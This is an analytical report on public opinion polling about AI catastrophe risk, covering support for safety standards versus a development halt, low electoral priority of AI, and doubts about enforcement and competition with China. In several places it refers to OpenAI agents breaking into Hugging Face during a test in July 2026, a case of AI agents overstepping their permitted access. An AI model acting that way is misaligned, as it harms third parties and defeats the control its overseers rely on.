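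People may prefer safeguards to a halt partly because of the kind of harm they expect. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears misuse can support controls on who uses AI and for what, instead of a halt. A halt would also prevent misuse of future models, but it would not stop criminals from misusing the models they can already obtain.

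Support for safety standards was much higher than support for stopping. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed the requirement. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation. For the 77 percent of Quinnipiac's sample who wanted development to slow down or stop, a slower pace was a benefit of the standards rather than a sacrifice. The same caveat applies to Gallup's finding that 80 percent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

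A fairer test would use a consequence that people dislike. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll didn't offer a halt as an option, so supporters of standards and supporters of a pause would both have chosen the careful approach.

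Many people also want to stay ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69 percent called this important, though Claims Journal notes that the results don't show how respondents rank it against safety. Voters who care about both have a reason to prefer standards or a slower pace to an American halt, which might give up the lead.

Other pollsters found the same preference for slowing down. In September 2026, CBS News reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which they might not want to give up. Quinnipiac's poll also found both this worry and a preference for a slower pace.

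None of this shows what people mean by a slowdown. Safety tests could slow development by taking time, or a law could limit the computing power developers use. Companies could also slow down by choice, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to do with the most advanced models. The 47 percent may include people who would be satisfied with such a promise, but they are probably a minority, since 74 percent of the same sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

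The pace of AI development also divides the parties more than safety rules do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a difference of 22 points. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards and no regulation, the parties differed by 5 points. Republicans who don't mind the speed of development may still want companies to meet safety requirements, so a law that sets standards could attract people who wouldn't support a law to slow AI down.

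Several other polls show that people want more regulation but can't show how strict they want it to be. The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent want AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25 percent want minimal regulation to promote innovation. People who want a permanent ban and people who want safety tests would give the same answer to each of these questions.

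Questions about using AI provide better evidence of moderation. In March, Quinnipiac asked whom people would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. According to Rutgers, people are similarly open to giving AI a role in decisions but not the final say. These answers concern present or near-term uses, and a pause on more powerful systems would not take away the scanning tool. They suggest an attitude toward AI in general more than an opinion about catastrophe.

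### Approval before release

Governments can control a dangerous product without banning it, as they do with drugs. The AI Policy Institute told voters that some officials wanted a safety review for AI similar to the one for new drugs, then asked which of two approaches they preferred. Sixty-eight percent chose a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release. Twenty percent chose "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies to test their own models and steps in mainly after problems occur. The second approach resembles the one Charlton has defended in Australia.

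The formal review was popular with Democrats, who preferred it by 76 to 15 percent, and with Republicans, at 64 to 24 percent. Voters gave similar answers when the institute asked about other kinds of checks:

| Choice or proposal | For more oversight | For less, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
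| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Bill requiring companies to test before release | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government safety testing of AI models | 59% | 23% |

The first three rows are forced choices, and the last three are single proposals presented with arguments for and against. Majorities of similar size favored oversight in both formats, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a particular wording.

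However, these questions don't show support for licensing, in which a regulator can refuse permission. "Required review" means that a company must submit its model to the government before release, but the question doesn't mention what happens if the model fails. The testing bill, as the question describes it, requires companies to conduct tests but doesn't prevent them from releasing a model with bad results. The comparison with drugs comes closest, because many people know that a drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market, but that option also mentions only a review.

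The nine in ten Australians who wanted a medicines-style regulator for AI came closer to endorsing licensing, but they weren't offered an alternative. The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't establish support for licensing either, because approval before deployment was only one part of the bill. To test this directly, pollsters could ask people to choose between a safety review that lets the government block models that fail and one that doesn't.

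People agree more about the need for checks than about who should do them. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, adults chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations ahead of technology companies. Government testing got the lowest support of the six items in the table, and fewer Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (65 percent) supported it. Some Democrats may have opposed it because a Republican administration would run the tests. Younger voters were less keen on compulsory checks, and only half of those under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review.

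Federal policy moved in the other direction. Claims Journal reports that the day before Quinnipiac released its September results, President Trump announced an agreement with Silicon Valley leaders in place of new federal rules. The executives agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls. The agreement is closest to the voluntary review that 22 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll chose. The moderate view of public opinion therefore gives the administration little support, because even if most people don't want a halt, most do want rules that companies have to follow.

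A medicine can't harm patients while it sits in a laboratory, but an AI system may be dangerous before anyone sells it, so requiring approval before release would protect people less fully from AI than from drugs. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that, so protection against loss of control would also require rules for training and testing. Voters who chose formal review may have assumed that it covered these stages, or may not have thought about them.

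### If nobody can meet the standards

The distinction between standards and a halt depends on whether developers can meet the standards. The law that 66 percent of respondents preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey would require guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. According to the institute's report, proponents of regulation argue that nobody has yet solved the problem of keeping AI under human control, and academic researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. If a regulator applied the requirement literally, perhaps no developer could comply, and the law would then have the effect of a ban.

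The standards could even be stricter than the ban. The ban applied only to systems more powerful than those in existence, so companies could have kept selling their existing ones, but the standards covered companies' most advanced models, including those already released. After the Hugging Face break-in, a strict regulator might have decided that OpenAI's current models failed the test and ordered the company to withdraw them.

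Most respondents probably took "guardrails" to mean that AI development would continue, as traffic does on a road with guardrails. The other option in the same question was the one that would stop development, so people who chose standards over a ban presumably expected the two to differ. They may also have assumed that the government would write rules that at least some companies could follow, as it does for cars and food.

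The wording also permits a much weaker policy. Companies would have to "implement" safety measures and include guardrails in their models that address extreme risks. A developer might satisfy such a law by installing the best safeguards available, even if they sometimes failed. The 82 percent statement was stricter because it called for companies to demonstrate control before they build. The same option could thus describe a complete halt or a list of precautions, and the 66 percent includes people who had either in mind, or neither.

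Aviation regulators let airlines fly aircraft that meet the rules, but can ground an aircraft that turns out to be unsafe. After two crashes, US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it out of service until November 2020. Few people would describe this as a ban on flying, because other planes kept operating. The equivalent for AI would be to stop one company's model until it was fixed. If every advanced model had the same defect, however, stopping them all would amount to a pause.

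It is uncertain what voters would choose if standards were impossible to meet and the only remaining options were a temporary ban or no rules. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, which suggests that most would choose it. On this reading, many supporters of standards would support a pause once they were convinced that the guardrails didn't work.

The pairings did not include another choice a government would have, relaxing the standards until companies could meet them. The 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" might object, but they were not necessarily agreeing to wait until someone invents one. Pollsters could ask whether the government should stop development or accept a lower standard if no company can show that its most advanced AI will stay under human control.

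## The view that AI catastrophe is a low political priority

People can answer polls about AI sincerely and still vote on other issues. If most do, governments can ignore public opinion on AI catastrophe without losing many votes.

This view explains the gap between public opinion and the law better than it explains differences between survey answers. Low priority can't explain why 66 percent of American voters chose standards over a temporary ban, because they could have chosen the ban without giving anything up. It might explain why voters have gotten neither policy.

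### Why warnings of extinction may not mobilize people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but that years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. It attributes this gap to three psychological barriers.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a school of thought in social psychology, people reminded that they will die become defensive, minimize or reject the reminder, and hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. A slogan saying that AI will kill everyone would therefore get attention at first, but most people would then dismiss it.

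People also underestimate exponential growth. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 1,000-fold in just under six years. Someone who expects it to increase by the same amount every seven months will predict 11-fold growth, and a forecast of dangerous AI within a few years will sound absurd to them.

Finally, people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* depict one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these films make the danger seem like a subject for entertainment.

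The paper supports these claims with general psychological research, including work on how people talk about cancer care, and does not test the three barriers on AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the claims because it influenced public opinion even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the Second World War. This is a reasonable defense of the argument about personal experience, but not of the argument about death, which implies that the film should have made viewers defensive too.

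Disbelief could also explain the lack of mobilization. The paper cites research in which both experts and the public considered AI catastrophe unlikely, and people who hold that view have reason to worry more about everyday concerns such as rent. A pollster could distinguish disbelief from avoidance by looking only at people who think a catastrophe is likely. If they also gave AI a low priority, avoidance would be the better explanation.

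### The Seismic Foundation survey

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies and tries to influence public attitudes to AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. The four want the public to demand regulation, and they recommend campaigns about everyday harms. Their results support that recommendation, so the details of the studies deserve attention.

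In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

The "use of AI" is a broad category, however. Some respondents may have been thinking about chatbots in offices and schools, and might have ranked "AI that escapes human control" higher. Others may not separate AI from their other troubles. Women and people with lower incomes were more worried about AI than average, and the paper argues that much of the public sees AI as one of many changes that make life more pressured and less stable.

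Trippenbach and colleagues also examined internet searches, which usefully record what people do. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the best-known public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The rise fits the argument that people respond to harm they can imagine in their own families. But few people would type "AI extinction" even if they were frightened, so the low figure is weak evidence about the level of concern.

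### How the message test worked

The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which dangers might move people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

Each respondent answered 15 questions using a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if respondents often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and it scores zero if they pick it as each equally often. Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total.

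Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

"Performance" in this test therefore means how compelling a message seemed compared with three others. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe anyone doing either. Because the scores are relative, one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. A campaign about extinction could still raise support for regulation, though by less than a campaign about jobs.

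Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero, rather than below it, without one unpopular message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. One or two badly written messages could have lowered the existential risk theme's average in the same way, although the researchers kept all the messages similar in length.

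According to the paper's summary, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of weapons of mass destruction was better received than extinction in general, and it can include AI catastrophe, such as an AI-designed disease that kills a large share of humanity. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

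Even concern about jobs, the most successful theme, may not affect people's politics. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely saw political action as a response to the risk to their own jobs. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Rating an issue and ranking it

Survey respondents can rate AI safety as very important without giving anything up, and calling it unimportant may feel careless. Trippenbach and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid this problem, which survey researchers call "top-box inflation". When people rank issues, they have to move something else down to move AI up, as they do when deciding how to vote or where to give money.

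An AP-NORC poll on AI published in October 2026 shows that people can call a goal highly important without ranking it above others. Of the 2,140 adults interviewed from September 24 to 28, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 in 10 called human control of it highly important (AP-NORC Center, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. A respondent who wants all four has not told the government which to choose when these goals conflict, as they would if a safety law slowed growth.

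About 8 in 10 respondents considered keeping AI under human control highly important, compared with only about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents were willing to give lower ratings, so politeness alone doesn't explain the 8 in 10 figure. The ratings show that the public cares more about keeping AI under human control than about winning a technology race, but not whether it cares more about human control than about wages.

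Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared for his job, also brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press. He could imagine machines killing everyone, but he worried mainly about self-driving trucks and saw nothing he could do to control where AI went. His is a single case, but it shows how a person can take the idea of catastrophe seriously without making it a political priority.

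Rankings show the order of a person's concerns but not how much more one matters than another. Someone who ranks AI fifth may care about it almost as much as about the issue they rank first. A new crisis can also push AI down the list while concern about AI stays the same or grows.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

The Seismic Foundation's survey and the message test took place in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in and the public warnings that surrounded it. If catastrophe had been a low priority only because it seemed abstract, these events should have made it a higher priority.

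Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1 percent between April and September 2026, even after the July break-in. Some people worried about AI may have said "unemployment" or "the cost of electricity", which Gallup would have counted under other categories. The question also asks about current problems, so a person who expects a catastrophe in 2040 might not mention it. Still, if AI catastrophe had become a leading national concern, the technology category would almost certainly have grown.

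Many more people name AI as an important issue when they can name several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on another AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults, conducted from October 8 to 12. Thirty-five percent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, far behind the economy (85 percent), the cost of living (84 percent), health care (69 percent) and the war with Iran (64 percent). These five figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three issues, and many of the 35 percent probably didn't put AI first.

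Even so, 35 percent is a large share for an issue that barely appears in Gallup's series. If one in ten of those people chose a candidate based on AI policy, they would make up 3.5 percent of the public, enough to change a close election if most of them favored the same candidate. The claim that nobody votes on AI is therefore an exaggeration. But we can't tell whether the incidents raised the figure without a result for the same question from before the summer.

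Other polls before the midterm elections also found that the economy was voters' top issue. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), on Gallup's pre-election survey, reports that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) lists the same three issues in the same order, with 50 percent of registered voters calling the economy extremely important and 50 percent saying so about health care. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that voters in both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on prices and the war.

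The election followed this pattern. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, reports that about 4 in 10 considered the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else, including health care, immigration, the war and AI. With so many voters polled, sampling error can't explain a gap of this size. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also found voters were most concerned with economics.

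The small effect of the incidents has at least two possible explanations. The break-in harmed a technology company that most people had never heard of, so it may have given the public a concrete example without making the danger personal. Or it may have worried people, but less than the war and high prices did at the time. If the first is right, an AI accident that injured ordinary people would change the rankings quickly. If the second is right, AI could rise in the rankings when the war ends or prices settle, even without another incident.

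### Jobs, electricity bills and data centers

The 35 percent who considered AI important to their vote did not all have catastrophe in mind. AI also affects jobs, schools and household bills, and the question didn't cover their reasons. The figure is at best an upper limit on the share of adults for whom catastrophe was a major voting issue, and the true share is probably much smaller.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20 percent a year earlier. A far larger share of adults, 8 in 10, told AP-NORC that protecting workers was highly important. Many people must therefore be concerned about other people's jobs rather than their own.

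Data centers had the clearest effect on the elections. Fortune (2025) reported that many voters associated them with rising electricity bills, and that this helped Democrats win major victories in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025. A year later, data centers were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). They were not the most important issue, but large majorities opposed building one in their community, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate state. Opposition had also grown during the year, from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, according to Quinnipiac figures reported by EconoTimes.

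The reasons people give for opposing data centers have little to do with catastrophe. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a *Washington Post* study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that candidates went from mostly praising data centers to mostly criticizing them. Their complaints included electricity costs, land, water and the small number of jobs. In polling published in April by Harvard's Salata Institute (2026), people's support depended most on whether they thought a data center would make their community a better or worse place to live, which suggests that even electricity prices are not the main concern.

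A person who votes against a data center because of noise may not object to the same company building it in another state, even though the models trained there could be just as dangerous. Local opposition might slow AI development by making computing power harder to obtain, whether or not the opponents want that result. Counting them as AI safety voters would greatly overstate the cause's political strength.

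Data centers also offer a test of whether opinions on AI affect votes. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and that their opposition helped Democratic candidates. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. Party loyalty may have mattered more to them, but many may not have had to choose between their party and their opinion. In the study that Brookings cites, Republican candidates were even more negative about data centers than Democratic ones.

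Voters may have had too little choice on AI policy as a whole. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on the issue. If no candidate offers what people want, their votes are weak evidence of how much they care about it.

### How low salience helps organized interests

Trippenbach and colleagues cite political science research showing that elites and institutions, rather than public demand, mainly determine policy on issues that most voters pay little attention to.

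In a hypothetical congressional district with 100,000 voters, 70,000 favor a strict AI safety law and 20,000 oppose it. If one in 100 supporters would change their vote over the law, a representative who opposes it loses 700 votes. If the opponents care more, perhaps because they work in the industry, and one in ten would change their vote, a representative who supports the law loses 2,000. Supporting the law is then the greater electoral risk even though most voters favor it, and even before any company has spent money on the campaign.

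Money can widen the gap. A company that could lose billions of dollars under a new law has good reason to hire lobbyists who follow every draft, whereas a typical supporter of the law won't know that a committee has weakened it. Companies can also try to defeat a lawmaker who supports regulation by paying for advertisements about subjects voters do care about, such as crime or taxes. The cryptocurrency industry has used campaign spending successfully in the United States, and by November 2025 AI's supporters were copying it. They had set up several super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) to help elect candidates inclined to avoid AI regulation.

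Lawmakers also have to guess what voters care about. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent included inflation, and 6 percent included AI or data centers. The staff answered before the summer's incidents, and given the exit polls, they probably underestimated how much data centers would matter to voters. But an aide who believes that voters don't care about AI has little reason to recommend a fight with a wealthy industry over it.

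Issues that few voters prioritize can still be strictly regulated. Few people would name aviation safety as the country's most important problem, yet airlines have to meet strict standards. The laws and agencies already exist, and regulators enforce the rules whether or not voters are paying attention. Supporters of AI safety have a harder task because they need Congress to create new powers. As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models, including the Sanders–Casar bill, had become law. One would expect this if few voters were pressing for the bills, but Congress also fails to pass bills that voters care about a great deal.

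Trippenbach and colleagues want to solve this problem by mobilizing people around jobs and children. They expect this to make AI in general a more prominent issue and create demand for laws that also reduce the more extreme risks. Public campaigns have changed policy before, and the paper cites research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect since 1945. But lawmakers can respond to these everyday concerns without doing anything about catastrophe. They could satisfy most campaigners by limiting children's access to chatbots or paying for retraining, while companies continued to build more powerful models under the same rules.

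## The view that people doubt limits could be enforced

People who care deeply about AI catastrophe may want strict limits but see little point in a halt that nobody could enforce. They expect the government to enforce limits badly or not at all, a rival country to continue in secret, or someone to build dangerous AI regardless of the law. Pollsters have found plenty of all three doubts, but much less evidence that these doubts reduce support for limits.

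### Distrust of government, parties and companies

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports on a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by the network and the polling firm YouGov. Two-thirds thought government policy would fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. In the full results from CBS News (2026), 20 percent were certain it would fail and 6 percent were certain it would succeed. Eighty percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans were doubtful.

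The CBS question did not separate doubt that the government would try from doubt that it could succeed, but other polls suggest that much of the doubt is about effort. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new government regulations. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted.

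The party difference in the CBS poll points the same way. Republicans are usually more skeptical of federal regulation, so if people mainly doubted the government's ability, Republicans would probably be more doubtful than Democrats. The distinction matters because people who think the government is too lax have a reason to demand stricter rules, while people who think it would handle any rules badly have a reason not to bother.

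Voters who want stricter rules have no obvious party to support. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March 2026, 20 percent thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were (Washington Times, 2026). Another 33 percent considered both parties inadequate, and 24 percent saw little difference between them. Some of that 24 percent may be satisfied with either party, so the 33 percent is the better measure of distrust.

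Few people trust companies either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Gallup's question covered every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, but trust in AI developers is similarly low. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the CBS poll, 78 percent thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain more power, although 71 percent also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine.

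### How distrust can raise or lower demand for rules

People who distrust companies have a reason to want rules, because they expect companies to do more harm without them. If they also distrust the government, they expect less benefit from those rules, because officials may not enforce them.

Someone who doubts that the government could enforce a law on AI companies can still have more reason to support it than someone who is sure it could. Suppose a woman thinks that AI companies left to themselves have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a well-enforced law would cut this to 2 percent. If she gives the government a one-in-four chance of enforcing the law, she expects it to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. Suppose a man trusts both the companies and the government. He thinks the companies pose a 1 percent risk and that the government would certainly enforce a law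 that removed it, so he expects a reduction of 1 percentage point.

Whether she would also support a halt depends on how much harm it would do. A 2-point reduction might easily justify safety tests that delay new models by a few months, but not a halt that delays new medicines by years. Doubts about enforcement therefore reduce support most for policies with large drawbacks. That could be one reason 66 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban.

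But the same government would have to enforce standards too. Distrust of government can explain the preference for standards only if people think a ban would be harder to enforce or would do more harm if it failed. A ban might even be easier to enforce, since checking whether a company is training a larger model is probably simpler than checking whether its guardrails would work in an emergency.

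Distrust of government does not seem to reduce demand for regulation much. Steven Kull, director of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, concluded after a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults that the public was wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October 2026, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less.

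Democrats had more doubts about the government than Republicans did, and they were also more likely to want more regulation. In Navigator's survey, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more. This is weak evidence about the effect of distrust, because party differences have many causes, but if distrust made people less willing to support regulation, one would expect the opposite pattern.

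### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined trust among individuals instead of parties. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States.

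After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that people who saw AI as a high risk gave ratings 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. High trust in government made a difference of only 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If distrust of government suppressed demand for rules, people with little trust should have given clearly lower ratings.

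Trust in technology companies had no significant effect either. This does not rule out the idea that distrust of companies raises demand, because the calculation held perceived risk constant. If distrust leads people to see AI as dangerous, its effect would show up as an effect of perceived risk.

People can also agree that AI "requires regulation" without supporting a halt, so distrust could still reduce support for stricter policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) addresses those policies more directly by relating trust to support for slowing down or banning AI.

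Lundgren and Tallberg then tested which features make a policy popular. In their conjoint experiment, each respondent chose between proposals in nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could measure how much each one changed the probability that people would choose a proposal. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

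| Change in the proposal | All areas | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +2.9 | +0.6 (not significant) | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International instead of national | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who wrote them or where they applied. Adding up the effects gives a predicted choice rate of 59 percent for international safety rules from governments and 41 percent for national innovation rules from technology firms. National safety rules from technology firms would get 53 percent, compared with 47 percent for international innovation rules from governments. On average, people would accept an author they like less to get rules with the purpose they prefer.

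In this experiment, greater trust in government strengthened people's preference for rules from governments over rules from companies. The survey, however, found no clear effect of trust on whether people wanted rules at all.

International rules had no advantage over national ones in the two countries that matter most for a pause. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The experiment can't show what would make a halt more popular, because none of its three areas concerned catastrophe and every proposal was a form of regulation.

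### Disagreement over who should be in charge

Eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025 preferred a careful approach to AI, but they disagreed about who should oversee it. Balara reported that 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government options total 61 percent, so most voters wanted public oversight, though no single body came close to a majority.

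Women and voters under 30 were among the most cautious groups in that poll, yet women and younger voters also tended to prefer that the industry monitor itself. The pollsters did not ask why, but these voters may doubt that politicians understand the technology well enough to regulate it. That would fit the idea that people want limits but question the government's ability to set them.

Navigator Research let Americans choose three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, including independent experts, an option the Fox poll did not offer. No body got a majority. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33 percent chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organization got 21 percent each, and 17 percent of people trusted nobody on the list.

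In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, a research organization, also found strong demand for oversight but uncertain trust. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

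The researchers treat people who gave that answer as having no opinion. The list had no "not sure" option, so this group probably includes both people who were undecided and people who distrusted every institution listed. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

People who cared more about oversight were more likely to name someone they trusted. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional point on the 10-point importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by 23 percent, and the odds of choosing the US government by 12 percent. One would expect the opposite if people who want strict oversight had given up on finding anyone to provide it.

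### Competition with China

President Trump and other opponents of strict rules argue that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. This argument combines two objections. One is that losing the lead would leave the country less wealthy and less secure. The other is that an American halt would be futile, because an AI that escaped human control in China could kill Americans too.

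Most voters seem willing to risk America's lead in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. Voters did care about the race, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. In the Gallup survey on safety rules and the pace of AI, only 9 percent would put speed first.

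Talking about China does persuade some people. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, the conservative polling group America's New Majority Project asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. Two-thirds still did not choose that option, even though repeating a question right after raising a threat may encourage people to change their answers.

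These results concern rules and speed, so they don't show how many people would accept a halt that put China ahead. They also provide little evidence about whether people think a halt by the United States alone would be futile.

The conservative group's poll provides better evidence of that doubt. In it, 74 percent of respondents, including 66 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. But distrust of a rival can lead people either to demand inspections or to reject an agreement, and these figures don't show which conclusion respondents drew.

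Researchers also take the enforcement problem seriously. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that holds back alone exposes itself to foreign progress. Both countries gain if both hold back, but only while each would have enough time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time runs out faster when the countries are more alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. In that case, compliance would not depend on goodwill.

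Some AI company leaders share the attitude that this explanation attributes to the public. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace of AI development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

Evidence on Chinese opinion is thin. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* surveyed students at elite universities and found that 35 percent favored a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43 percent opposed it. These students don't represent the country. Among Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents, support for regulating AI was 5.6 out of 7, as high as anywhere they surveyed.

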